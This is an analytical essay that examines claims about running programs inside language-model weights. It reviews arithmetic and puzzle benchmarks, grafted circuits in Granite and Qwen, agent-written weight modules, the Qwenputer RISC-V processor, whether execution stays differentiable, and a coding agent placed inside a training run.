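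The summary of Percepta's post says that even multiplying two numbers or solving small Sudokus is "nearly impossible" for language models without tools. That is too strong for multiplication. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested multiply three-digit numbers correctly more than 90 percent of the time without written reasoning. Under the same condition, frontier models cannot multiply five-digit numbers. This pattern would be expected if a single forward pass can perform only a limited number of steps.

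An average accuracy of 90 percent is still poor for a computer. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes a stricter measure, the zero-error horizon, which is the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. To reach a horizon of 99 in multiplication, a model must get all 9,801 products of two numbers from 1 to 99 right. A pocket calculator gets every product right until the numbers no longer fit on its display.

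Models have improved fastest at Sudoku. Tzamos cites Sudoku-Bench, on which Seely (2025) reported that leading models solved fewer than 15 percent of puzzles unaided. That benchmark uses variants of Sudoku, but models also did badly on small, ordinary puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), nearly all of the six models tested failed Sudoku at every level of difficulty. The same month, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of the 200 very hard puzzles that Davis and colleagues gave them. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54 percent of a sample of 50, and GPT-6 Astra solved 68 percent. These must be unaided scores, since a model with Python could solve every puzzle by search.

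Much of models' ability to solve such puzzles depends on visible reasoning. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested 51 models on a range of logic puzzles, and those released before late 2024 solved almost none. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 82 of 300 with reasoning switched on and 1 of 300 in its standard setting. These results do not show that a model executes a fixed algorithm, because it may reach a solution by any mixture of deduction, guessing and checking.

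Long procedures with a known method are a better test of execution, and people have argued since 2025 about what models' failures on them show. "The Illusion of Thinking", by Shojaee and colleagues, argued that reasoning models only appear to think, because they fail once a puzzle gets long enough. "A Knockout Blow for LLMs", in Communications of the ACM, emphasised their trouble with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 255 moves with eight discs. Sinha and colleagues replied that the models follow the right plan for many moves and then make a mistake, so the failure is one of execution, not reasoning. That is a fair defence of the models' reasoning, but premise 2 is only about execution.

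They also measured how many dictionary words a model could add up in one turn and be right at least 80 percent of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tested got past six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 steps. These results slightly overstate how well the models can run programs, because the words can be added in any order or in groups, while most programs must run in sequence.

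GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may well go further. Small error rates still compound for them, even with tools. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (November 2026), agents worked through long tasks at the command line. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed each segment 88 percent of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 74 percent, so over six segments their success rates fell to 47 and 16 percent.

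A model that made one mistake in 10,000 steps would be accurate enough for fairly long arithmetic. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by hand takes 400 single-digit products and roughly as many additions, and the model would get the answer right about 92 percent of the time. But it would make about a hundred mistakes per run on a million-instruction program like Percepta's Sudoku solver, so Tzamos's more careful claim, about reliability over long computations, still holds at that scale.

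## Writing programs into the weights of a working language model

Percepta's machine can run a Sudoku solver but can't explain one, because its weights hold an interpreter and no knowledge of language. Premise 5 of Tzamos's argument is that developers can add abilities to a model's weights the way they add modules to software. This requires one network that can both run programs and use language. In 2026 several people tried to build one by grafting, which means adding compiled weights to a trained language model.

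### Compilers for small transformers

Compiling programs into transformers began as a way to understand transformers. In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav published RASP, a programming language whose operations match what a transformer layer can do. Its `select` operation compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition, much as attention matches queries with keys. The `aggregate` operation then gives each position the average of the values at the positions it selected. The remaining operations work on each position separately, as the feed-forward part of a layer does. To reverse the word "stop", a RASP program numbers the letters from 0 to 3 and makes position i select position 3 − i. Position 0 receives the p, position 1 receives the o, and so on, which produces "pots".

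RASP came with an interpreter that runs its programs on an ordinary computer. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Tracr gives each variable its own entries in the vector and builds as many layers as the program's longest chain of dependent operations requires. Lindner's team wanted test cases for interpretability research, since a tool for finding the algorithm inside a network is easiest to check on a network whose algorithm is known. ALTA, which Peter Shaw and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, added loops by compiling programs for a design that applies the same layer repeatedly.

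Tracr and ALTA produce networks that each do one task and have no language ability. Two features of real language models kept researchers from writing such programs into the models' weights.

The first obstacle is normalisation. Before each part of a layer, a modern language model rescales the whole vector, usually by dividing every entry by the vector's root mean square. Suppose a vector has two entries and a program has stored 8 in the first. If the language model has put 6 in the second, the root mean square is √((64 + 36)/2), or about 7.07, and the program reads back 1.13. If the second entry is 60, the program reads back 0.19. Tracr's programs assume that stored values come back unchanged. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Tanmay Sah, an independent researcher, notes that the unknown scaling factor can vary more than 250-fold.

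A trained model also has no spare entries, because training spreads many features across all of them. Sah tried to clear room for an arithmetic circuit inside the existing vectors of IBM's Granite 4.2 3B. The circuit got 97.5 percent of its sums right, but the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 14.3 to 1,743.

Weng and colleagues (2024) and Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) avoided these obstacles by training the language model to work with a compiled module or to imitate one, but training brings back the uncertainty that compiling removes.

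### Six-digit sums in Granite and Qwen

Sah's method uses no training. It leaves the 2,560 original entries of each vector in place and adds new ones for the circuit, 1,140 in Granite and 2,555 in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. The weights between old and new entries are zero, so the circuit and the language model affect each other inside the network only through the normalisation, which averages over both sets of entries.

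The appended entries are mostly close to zero, so they lower the average, and the normalisation then makes every entry too large. In Granite, the entries are too large by a factor of √(3,700/2,560), or about 1.2. Sah cancels this by shrinking the normalisation weights of the original entries in the same proportion. Without this correction, Qwen's score on a set of school science questions fell by 54 points.

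The circuit's own numbers need protection too. Sah stores a reference r, whose value is 1, beside each number x. The normalisation multiplies both by the same unknown factor, so x/r is still right, but a feed-forward unit can't divide. In these models a unit computes SiLU(a) × b, where SiLU(a) = a/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) and the weights determine a and b. If the weights make a = −cr and b = −cx for some constant c, the unit's output is

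SiLU(−cr) × (−cx) = (x/r) × t²/(1 + eᵗ), with t = cr

The unknown factor changes t but not x/r. Sah uses a row of units in which each c is about 1.73 times the one before. A different factor shifts every t, so some units output more and others less, but the values of t²/(1 + eᵗ) still add up to about 1.495. Dividing the row's total output by 1.495 therefore gives x/r, with an error below one part in 100,000 if the row is long enough.

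Rounding can still cause errors, as in Percepta's memory lookup. Sah proves that every carry in the circuit is correct with 32-bit numbers. With the 16-bit format that language models normally use, the proof fails for larger column totals, and Granite makes a few mistakes.

In Granite, the first 11 layers read the sum, the next 19 calculate, and the last 10 turn the result into tokens. Once the circuit writes its last digit, its contribution to the token scores returns to exactly zero, and the original weights determine the next word. Sah tested this handover on 50 sums placed mid-sentence. Granite got the sum right and continued fluently in 98 percent of cases, and Qwen did so in all of them.

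An early version shows how a correct circuit can still make the model around it less accurate. Granite normally packs up to three digits into one token, but this version wrote one digit per token. On 60 school maths problems, Granite's score fell from 68 to 37 percent. The circuit had calculated the right result in 18 of the 19 problems that Granite now got wrong but had previously got right, but the rest of the model misread the unfamiliar digit format. Writing the digits in Granite's usual groups raised the score to 70 percent.

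The table gives the main arithmetic results. The fine-tuning comparison uses a separate set of sums, so it has its own scores for the original and grafted models.

| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Main test (1,200 sums): original model | 15.67% | 47.33% |
| Grafted model, counting only what the circuit writes | 99.17% | 100% |
| Grafted model, whole-number answer in the text | 97.08% | 99.50% |
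| Comparison test: original model | 24.7% | 73.7% |
| Fine-tuned model | 42.2% | 61.7% |
| Grafted model | 96.7% | 99.7% |

Fine-tuning made Qwen worse, but this is weak evidence about what training could achieve, because the run lasted only 400 steps on 12,800 examples and updated only a small set of added weights. The comparison with Python is more informative, because Granite scored 100 percent when ordinary software recognised each sum and sent it to Python. The graft is therefore no more accurate than the Python call it replaces.

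The circuit also handles less than "six-digit arithmetic" suggests. It adds and subtracts numbers up to 999,999, but it multiplies only when the two factors have at most seven digits in total. It does nothing if it doesn't recognise the format, as with "888+-25=". Across eight ways of writing a sum, accuracy was 94 percent in Granite and 97 percent in Qwen.

The evidence that the graft leaves language ability intact is stronger. Sah fixed the tests and the acceptable losses in advance, and both models passed every test. Over 4,392 questions on maths, science, logic and medical research, Granite's score rose from 56.5 to 56.9 percent and Qwen's from 66.1 to 66.4. The circuit stayed off for all 10,534 texts that should not have triggered it, which included dates, computer code and sums just outside its range. Neither model gained more than one percentage point on the maths word problems, which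 suggests that arithmetic mistakes cause few of their errors there.

The circuit has fewer than 2.4 million non-zero weights in either model, under 0.06 percent of the total. But widening the matrices doubled the memory Granite needed, because nearly all the added weights are zeros and ordinary storage includes them. Software that skips the zeros reduced the increase to about 16 percent.

This is a calculator and falls well short of a general-purpose computer. It has no program counter, no loop and no memory it can update as it runs, and it computes its answer in a fixed number of layers, so it can't compute anything outside the class TC⁰. A user can give it new numbers but not a new program. Sah's compiler has also produced circuits for short logical expressions and for majority votes among five bits, but it adds each one to the weights separately. Sah acknowledges that loops of unlimited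 length would need an execution trace like Percepta's.

### Modules that AI agents write

Sah had to solve the normalisation problem mathematically before writing any weights. In November 2026 other researchers began giving this work to AI agents. A paper by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues, described in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026), prompted much of this. Takehi's team asked GPT-6 Astra to make the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths without training it. Astra changed 0.016 percent of the weights, and the model's score on a standard maths test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

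The edit fixed a known fault that made the model repeat its reasoning, so it probably let the model use an ability it had already learned in training. The programmer Matthew Honnibal called the paper misleading because it did not separate what a model can do by reading weights from what it can do by running code. Sean Goedecke argued that Astra had taken the same steps a human researcher would.

In *Weight-Space Micromachines*, Papailiopoulos (2026) used agents to add new modules to a small model. He had worked with Giannou on the 2023 looped transformer, whose weights the team picked by hand, a process he recalls as "quite painful". This time he gave the job to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent ran the model, read its mistakes, looked for a pattern that a simple mechanism could fix, wrote that mechanism as weights and attached it. If the score went up, the agent kept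 the module and repeated the process.

Each module sits beside the model's own weights and stays off until something in the text or the model's internal state triggers it. Until then the model's output is identical to the original's, bit for bit. The modules fall into a few groups:

- Exact tools include a calculator, logic solvers and trackers that follow how a situation changes. The calculator raised accuracy on multiplication of four- and five-digit numbers from near zero to 100 percent.
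- Some modules enforce instructions about the form of an answer.
- Others intervene in the model's reasoning. One detects likely mistakes and makes the model think again, which raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 52 to 56 percent. Another lets it try a problem several times and vote on the result.
- A vision module, part of which is trained, lets a text model do sums with handwritten digits.

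Adding nine modules raised Qwen3-0.6B-Base's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 41 to 55 percent. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, modules raised its score from 13 to 35 percent.

Papailiopoulos compared five conditions: the model alone, the model with modules, the model after reinforcement learning (training that rewards right answers), reinforcement learning with the modules attached, and modules added after reinforcement learning. These controls are useful because they show how much ordinary training could have achieved. On BIG-Bench Hard, reinforcement learning alone reached 54 percent, about the same as modules alone, while training with modules attached reached 60 percent. On IFEval, the modules' advantage almost disappeared, with 46 percent for reinforcement learning alone and 48 percent for the combination.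 The advantage was largest on GSM8K, where reinforcement learning alone reached 68 percent, training with modules attached reached 80 percent, and adding eight modules after training reached 83 percent.

None of the five conditions gives the plain model extra attempts and a vote, which would be the fair comparison for the voting module. Another concern is that an agent that designs modules from a model's mistakes on a benchmark, and keeps those that raise the score, may exploit regularities in the questions. However, most of the modules also worked in a larger model of the same family after Papailiopoulos refitted their connections, so those modules don't depend on the quirks of one set of weights.

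Agents can also write an entire network. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to build small transformers for 17 tasks without training them. On all 13 tasks with a known algorithm, such as sorting and multiplication, the transformers made no errors on 2,000 new examples.

To compute the greatest common divisor, Opus repeatedly replaced a pair of numbers with their difference and the smaller number. Starting from 48 and 18, this gives (30, 18), (12, 18), (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and finally (6, 0), after which the pair stops changing. The network repeats a block of three units 1,000 times, which is exactly the number of repeats needed for 999 and 1. This is another circuit of fixed depth, and larger numbers may need more repeats than it has.

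Opus did less well when it had no algorithm to copy. To judge whether a film review was positive, it wrote 1,515 word patterns and a rule that reverses praise after a word such as "not". It did better than always giving the most common answer on three of four language tasks, but not on the fourth, recognising paraphrases. Mehta and colleagues did not attach any of these networks to a language model, so their results show only that agents can now do the kind of work Tracr was built for.

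### When the program is only approximate

*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) uses "compile" in a looser sense. Its system turns an English description, such as "classify if this is urgent", into an adapter, a set of adjustments to the weights of a frozen Qwen3-0.6B. One language model first rewrites the description and adds examples. A second model, trained on millions of examples of such tasks, uses the result to generate about 38.5 million adapter weights in a single pass. The adapter is a 23-megabyte file that a laptop can run offline.

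On their benchmark, the small model gave exactly the right output 73.78 percent of the time with adapters and 9.84 percent without them. Qwen3-32B, a model about fifty times as large, scored 68.70 percent. On 1,618 descriptions from real users, the small model with adapters roughly matched Qwen3-32B, scoring 50.68 percent against 51.85 percent.

These adapters are useful where nobody can write down exact rules. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 functions and had a language model write Python for each. For 33 of them, the Python failed on all four test inputs, while the adapters got 63.6 percent of those inputs right. But an adapter that fails on a quarter of inputs cannot provide exact execution, and it produces no intermediate steps to compare with a program's.

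### A processor that uses the model's layers as memory

Qwenputer, Agrawal's processor inside Qwen 3.5 4B, comes much closer to what Tzamos described. It depends on a feature of the host. Three-quarters of Qwen's layers replace ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer in which each head keeps a table of numbers whose size never changes. When a key points to exactly one row of the table, the layer updates that row as follows:

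new = g × old + β × (v − g × old)

Here v is the value to store, g is a gate that controls forgetting, and β is the strength of the write. Each write also multiplies every other row by g. In normal use, g and β lie between 0 and 1, so old contents fade and new values blend with them. Agrawal sets both to 1. Writing 8 over a 3 then gives 3 + (8 − 3) = 8, and every other row stays the same, so the table works as computer memory.

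Sah's circuit uses the same kind of layer in Qwen but sets the gate to 0, which wipes the table at every token. That is enough for a calculator that only needs a few nearby digits, but a computer has to keep stored values from one token to the next. Unlike Percepta's machine, Qwenputer also replaces old values when it writes new ones, and its memory doesn't grow as the program runs.

The processor occupies 11 new layers in front of Qwen's 32 and follows RISC-V, an open instruction set that real chips use. Each instruction produces a few tokens, which identify a memory row, give the value to write there and mark the end of the step. The processor passes the official RISC-V tests, and programs give the same results on it as on an ordinary emulator. In one test it executed 18 million instructions without an error or outside correction. It runs programs in C and in MicroPython, a compact version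 of Python unrelated to Xu and colleagues' MicroPy. It also runs the game Doom, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI model gets a 32-bit RISC-V CPU compiled directly into its weights*.

Agrawal didn't train Qwen to use the processor. Qwen writes a tool call in the format it already knows, and the new layers run the program and write the reply where an outside tool's answer would normally appear. *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, points out that a driver outside the model still has to load the processor's basic software into the tables and hide the trace from Qwen's own layers. The model still runs the program by the test for execution, because the weights carry out every instruction and the driver only loads and routes.

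On three sets of arithmetic questions, Qwenputer did about as well as the same model with Python:

| | Original Qwen | Qwenputer | Qwen with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of large numbers | 72.5% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Multiplication of large numbers | 55% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Longer chains of multiplication and division | 90% | 100% | 97.5% |

Each set has only 40 questions, so a 2.5-point difference is one question. The few errors probably occurred when Qwen wrote the request or copied the answer, since the processor and Python calculate exactly. According to the forum post, a score of 100 percent on another benchmark in Agrawal's chart comes from an earlier version with a much simpler processor.

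The graft more than doubles the model's size, to 9 billion parameters according to the download page for divagr1925's *Qwen3.5-4B-Qwenputer*. The 18.8-gigabyte file still fits on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Others have taken the same approach, including dbreunig, who compiled the processor of the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s games console, into a Qwen3.5 model in *nesformer*.

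### A language model inside a language model

A processor that runs any program can also run another neural network. QwenPU, Agrawal's extension of Qwenputer, adds a unit that works on several numbers at once. It runs stories260K, a language model with 260,000 weights that writes children's stories. Chawla and Dhiman calculate that QwenPU needs about 25,000 tokens of processor activity for each character of a story.

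Their own system, LM2, avoids this overhead by compiling a story generator into layers without a processor in between. They trained the generator with neurons that output only 0 or 1 and add up a limited number of inputs, so that every total stays within the range that bfloat16 represents exactly. Each hidden layer of the generator fits exactly into one feed-forward part of the host, and the combined model writes one character per token.

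The host is Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 40 compiled layers in front of its original 24. The generator's output exactly matched that of a separate whole-number version in runs of 300 characters. The added layers did little damage to the host, which gave the same 32-token continuation as before for 15 of 16 prompts. The host correctly routed 56 of 60 messages, either to the generator or past it. Its four mistakes included sending the generator requests for a haiku and for the history of the Eiffel Tower.

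The restrictions made the generator worse at writing stories. It needs 1.145 bits per character to encode unseen stories, compared with 0.894 for stories260K (fewer bits mean better predictions), and within a few sentences its stories become inconsistent about who is in them. The combined file is 18.1 gigabytes, which is very large for a host with 0.8 billion parameters. Chawla and Dhiman didn't compare the system with running a small story model alongside the host, which they acknowledge may take fewer resources.

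### Any program or one function

LM2 and QwenPU show that a more general system can require much more computation. A compiled function can give its answer in one forward pass per token, but changing the function means changing the weights. A compiled processor accepts a new program at any time, but it may need thousands of passes to do the same work. Most systems people built in 2026 are compiled functions.

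| System | Addition | Host | What it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A CPU Inside an LLM* | Arithmetic circuit | Granite 4.2 3B, Qwen 3.5 4B | One fixed function |
| Papailiopoulos | Modules written by an agent | Qwen3-0.6B and others | One fixed function per module |
| Mehta and colleagues | None; each network stands alone | None | One fixed function per network |
| Zhang and colleagues | Learned adapter | Qwen3-0.6B | One approximate function per adapter |
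| LM2 | Story generator | Qwen3.5-0.8B | One fixed function |
| Qwenputer | RISC-V processor | Qwen 3.5 4B | Any program that fits in its memory |
| QwenPU | RISC-V processor with a vector unit | Qwen 3.5 4B | Any program that fits in its memory |

The console processor in nesformer belongs with the last two if it implements the full instruction set. Qwenputer is the clearest case of a language model that both holds a conversation and runs arbitrary programs in its own layers, so premise 2 no longer depends on a machine that can only run programs. Premise 5 also requires modules to build on one another, as they do in ordinary software. Papailiopoulos has attached as many as 14 modules to one model and found that their gains add up, but this does not establish whether one module can make the next more powerful.

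## What a model gains by running programs itself

Qwen with Python as a tool does about as well at arithmetic as Qwenputer, and Granite with Python does slightly better than Granite with Sah's grafted circuit. Premise 4 of Tzamos's argument is that running programs internally gives a model something tools do not, so it has to rest on an advantage other than accuracy. People have suggested speed, easier serving, and a training signal that can pass through the running program. Premise 5 concerns a later stage, in which developers, or the models themselves, add one program after another to the weights.

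### The same program on an ordinary processor

At its reported speed, Percepta's machine executes at least 6,000 WebAssembly instructions a second. An ordinary WebAssembly runtime translates the instructions into machine code, which lets a single laptop core execute roughly a billion of them a second. If every instruction takes five tokens, the ordinary processor is about 170,000 times faster, so a program that it finishes in one second would take the transformer nearly two days. The transformer is slower because it needs five passes through a network of 63,500 weights, or more than 300,000 multiplications, for each instruction, while the processor needs about one operation.

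In a Hacker News discussion opened by u1hcw9nx, mike_hearn argued that a transformer that runs programs internally should be compared with one that writes a program for a normal computer to run. That seems correct, because both must write the program first and they differ only in what runs it. Another reader guessed that the transformer would be about 10,000 times less efficient than a processor, which was an underestimate.

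Calling a tool could be faster even for very short programs, where the time taken by the call could matter more than the speed of execution. Tzamos's own example starts a new Python process to add 3 and 5, which is slow. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026) reports measurements for a faster method, in which the calling software keeps a WebAssembly module ready in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment). A complete call, including converting the input and output, took between 256 and 398 microseconds. Percepta's machine writes 8 to 12 tokens in that time, and its trace for 3 + 5 has 17 tokens, so the sandbox would finish first.

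The result changes for a program the model has just written, because the runtime must compile it before the first run. Compiling raised the time per call to about 5.5 milliseconds, long enough for the transformer to write 165 tokens, or about 33 instructions. In-model execution is probably faster on programs shorter than that, though the break-even point is only a rough estimate because the two sets of figures come from different machines. The saving is also only a few milliseconds, while a typical call to a language model takes about 800 milliseconds by the same paper's estimate.

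These figures also favor the transformer, since 30,000 tokens a second is the speed of a tiny network that can't use language. A language model with billions of weights generates text far more slowly, so it could match that speed only if the trace bypassed most of its layers.

The fast attention may be more useful than the computer Percepta built with it, as one reader in the discussion thought. Tzamos suggests that a model with two-number heads could propose tokens quickly while a slower model checks them. No outside tool speeds up language generation in this way. But the idea depends on large models working well with such small heads, and it would be just as useful if the model never ran a program.

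### Serving, sealed systems and changes of plan

Tool calls can disrupt batching, the practice of applying each layer of a network to many users' texts at once. Servers batch because loading the network's weights from memory takes much longer than using them. A text that stops for a tool call drops out of the batch, and the server must either hold the text's keys and values in memory until the result arrives or compute them again. The user hedgehog called this a significant problem with frequent tool calls, especially during training. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah lists uninterrupted batching as an advantage of grafting, because the circuit calculates during forward passes that the model makes anyway.

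This point is fair for Sah's circuit, but it doesn't apply to a machine that writes a long trace. A program that takes a million tokens occupies its place in the batch for a million passes, on hardware that costs much more than a processor that could finish the same program in a fraction of a millisecond. While a text is paused, a server can also give its place to another user. D-Machine argued in u1hcw9nx's thread that developers who want to avoid interruptions could add a fixed layer of ordinary graphics-processor code, without making a transformer imitate a computer.

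Sah's circuit takes extra computation on every text, even one without a sum, whereas a tool takes almost none until the model calls it. With the software that skips the zeros, Granite took 130 milliseconds to read a 2,048-token prompt, compared with 96 without the circuit. For Qwen, the time rose from 291 to 434 milliseconds.

The practical case for grafting is strongest when a system accepts only a file of weights. Sah's examples are machines cut off from any network and runtimes that perform only matrix arithmetic. If nobody can install an interpreter there, a program in the weights may be the only exact program the model can use.

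A good sandbox may remove the security objection to running code outside the model. ToolPro, the system in *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026), compiles a language model's Rust programs to WebAssembly and runs them without network or file access. A program can reach the outside only through one function, which the host controls, and every request must be marked as a read or a write. One Hacker News reader argued that a model without tools is safer because it has no tools for anyone to corrupt. Another replied that attackers can still hide instructions in the text the model reads, so the gain is small.

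The reader maytc suggested a different benefit, that a model running its own program can change its approach partway through. Suppose a search for a route has hit a million dead ends, all starting with the same wrong turn. A model that could read the program's trace as it grew might notice the pattern, stop, and write a better program.

Percepta's machine can't detect that a search has become pointless and stop it, because it contains only an interpreter, which keeps applying the next instruction. Qwenputer has a language model that could detect the problem, but its driver hides the trace from that part of the network. A system that could do this would need language layers that read the trace and can interrupt the program. An ordinary program running outside the model can also report on its progress, and a scaffold can pause it every thousand steps and show its state to the model. Running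 the program inside the model would still avoid the hand-off, and reading every step might help in ways that occasional reports don't, though that is an open question. A long trace would also quickly fill the context window.

### Where the gradient stops

If training could adjust a program while it ran, that would be a better reason to run it inside the model than any serving advantage. Percepta promised this in the disputed passage of its post, and we can check its claim that the process "remains differentiable" against the design.

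The lookup with the query (i, 1) returns the value at the address closest to i. Training the query by gradient descent depends on how the output changes when i changes slightly. If address 3 holds a 5, the output is 5 when i is 3, 3.01 or 3.4, and just past 3.5 it jumps to whatever address 4 holds. The slope of the output is therefore zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Small changes to a key likewise leave the output unchanged. If the program should have read address 4 instead of address 3, the gradient doesn't indicate this. The user yorwba made this objection in u1hcw9nx's thread within two days of the post.

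A gradient does reach the stored values. If the stored 5 becomes 5.01, the lookup returns 5.01, and the additions and multiplications that follow pass the change on. So the claim is true in the narrow sense that one can calculate how a small change in a stored number affects a later one, as long as the program reads the same cells and takes the same branches. This works only for numbers that stay in the vectors, because writing a result as a token rounds it, and 8 and 8.01 both become 8.

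Ordinary software can do this much too. Automatic differentiation, the technique that calculates gradients when developers train neural networks, also works on many numerical programs outside transformers. If a program branches, it calculates gradients along the path the program took. austegard.com therefore goes too far in calling compiled weights "the only game in town" for training through a computation. Percepta's passage contrasts them with a tool that returns plain text, but developers can use other kinds of tools.

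Softmax attention would give the keys and queries a gradient, at the cost of precision. Let s be the scores after scaling, w the shares that softmax calculates from them, v the stored values and o the output. Then

o = Σ wⱼvⱼ and ∂o/∂sⱼ = wⱼ(vⱼ − o)

The second formula gives the change in the output per unit of change in one score. Suppose addresses 1 to 4 hold 2, 7, 5 and 9, and the program reads address 3. With ordinary softmax and the scores from Percepta's formula, the lookup returns about 6.4 instead of 5. The gradient for address 4's score is about 0.6, which is large enough to learn from, but programs can't run on a memory with errors like that.

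Multiplying the query by 30 sharpens the attention enough that the lookup returns 5, correct to eight decimal places. But the gradient for address 4 falls to a few billionths. Sharper attention makes the computation more accurate but leaves a weaker gradient for training.

People have tried several compromises in other networks:

- Tzamos's own proposal, softmax over the k best keys, gives a gradient to those keys only. If the right address isn't among them, training can't find it.
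- Straight-through estimation uses the hard choice to compute the output, then calculates the gradient as if the choice had been soft. As yorwba pointed out, the fast search doesn't help with the second half, because a soft choice involves every stored key. For a trace of five million tokens, that brings back the cost that Percepta's method removes.
- The Gumbel-softmax trick adds random noise to the scores and makes the choice gradually sharper during training. D-Machine, who had read a number of papers that use it, described the results as unstable and hard to tune.

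Even a perfect gradient may be of little use across a long program. For example, a loop that doubles a number 30 times multiplies any change in the starting number by about a billion. Most programs also can't be slightly wrong in any useful sense. mike_hearn asked why anyone would want to send gradients through a Sudoku solver. The rules are already exact, and nobody wants training to change them.

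A better use would be to put a partly correct program into the weights and let training improve it. One reader proposed starting with a set of hand-written rules that classifies 80 percent of cases correctly. This might work for a simple classifier with soft rules. It is harder for a general interpreter, because a small change to one weight can break every program.

austegard.com offers some evidence on learning in machines of this kind. Before compiling its own version, the project spent five phases trying to train one from scratch. The model learned to fetch both numbers from the stack perfectly, and it learned when to add them, but not how. Starting with easier programs raised the number of perfect traces from 0 to 39 out of 50. So the lookups, which look like the hard part in the analysis above, were learnable, and the feed-forward layers failed at arithmetic. The experiment doesn't test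 what training would do to an interpreter that already works.

Developers can also train a model to use a program without passing gradients through the program. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when the final answer is right, and it works whether the program runs in the weights or in a Python sandbox. Papailiopoulos got his best results on school maths by combining modules with this kind of training. Neither Percepta nor austegard.com has reported a run in which passing gradients through an executing program improved a language model, so the differentiability argument is still a proposal.

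### What happens when modules accumulate

Tzamos's model for growth is the software library, which is valuable largely because its routines can call one another. A routine that finds a median can call a sorting routine and pick the middle item from the list it returns. Circuits in a transformer can't easily do that, because the layers run once per token in a fixed order. Sah's calculator takes up the whole depth of Granite, from the layers that read the sum to those that write the digits, so a second circuit that needed the answer would have no layers left in that pass. It could use the answer only after it appeared in the text, which is also where a tool would put it.

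An interpreter in the weights solves this problem. Programs on Qwenputer can call each other as they would on any RISC-V processor. But the library then consists of ordinary RISC-V programs, which a real chip would run much faster, and adding to it doesn't change the weights. Premise 5 needs modules that are in the weights and also combine well, but developers currently have to choose between these two properties.

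A module and the model around it can also interfere with each other. In one of Sah's runs, the grafted Qwen got 7 of 1,200 sums wrong, although the circuit had calculated the right number in all seven. Given "10+ -8=", the circuit wrote 2 and switched off, and the language model then wrote a 0 after it, making the answer 20. Errors like this are rare and mostly disappear when the sum is part of a sentence, but they show why testing a module separately isn't enough.

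A module also has to suit the design of the model it is placed in. Sah tried a circuit for logical expressions in Google's Gemma 4 E4B, whose later layers share keys and values. In those layers, the circuit got 48 percent of its answers right. In the earlier layers, it got every answer right once Sah had accounted for how the model scales its vectors. A developer who replaces one language model with another doesn't have to adapt a Python function in this way.

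A network with many modules needs a way to decide when each one runs. *A CPU Inside an LLM* uses guards, small circuits that check the surrounding text. When Sah removed them, the calculator switched on for 27 percent of unsuitable prompts in Granite and 36 percent in Qwen. Accuracy on genuine sums also fell, to 67 percent in Granite and 36 percent in Qwen. Sah had to correct the guards repeatedly. An early set let the calculator answer every prompt in which only the first number had a dollar sign, until Sah added a rule for currency.

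A guard checks the form of the text but not its purpose. If a teacher's report begins "Asked for 3 + 5, the pupil wrote 3 + 5 =", it should continue with the pupil's wrong answer, but a calculator triggered by the form would probably supply 8. A language model that chooses when to call a tool can use the context, though it also makes mistakes, such as guessing when it should have called Python. Each new module adds a guard that must not conflict with the others. Papailiopoulos has got as many as 14 modules to work together, which is encouraging, but ordinary software libraries have thousands of routines.

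The comparison with software libraries has another weakness, because tools accumulate too. An agent can write a function today, save it, and call it next month, and any other model with access to the file can call it too. People can correct or delete the function without changing any weights. The model needs some description of each tool, which uses up part of its context window, but it can search for tools as it searches for anything else.

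Zhang and colleagues have built adapters that fall between the two, because they are weights but stay in separate files. The researchers expect large models to build such tools instead of solving every problem themselves. The library can grow indefinitely without the adapters interfering with each other, because they don't have to share a network at the same time.

### An agent inside the training run

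Tzamos also envisages a model that improves its own weights, which would be a more radical kind of growth. Most of what people call self-improvement is less direct. In March 2026, for example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, an agent that runs experiments on training a language model. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the agent adjusted the code and initial settings of a different, much smaller model, not its own.

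The experiments in doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) come closer to what Tzamos has in mind. The company placed a coding agent inside a network's training run. Training normally changes only the weights, but this agent could also change the data, the objective, the rule for updating the weights and the design of the network. It inspected the network's internal state, looked for something the network was failing to learn, wrote a short program to compute it, and inserted the program as a "code layer". Gradient descent kept training the rest of the network, including how much it relied on the new layer.

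The agent devised a measurement, which doubleAI calls the phantom gradient, to find where a program would help. An ordinary gradient shows how to adjust a network's existing parts. The phantom gradient measures "unmet demands", so it presumably shows where the network would benefit from a part it lacks. The agent first used it on nanochat, a small language model. One layer the agent wrote for nanochat calculates gradients of the network's hidden vectors within a single forward pass and uses them to correct the network's errors.

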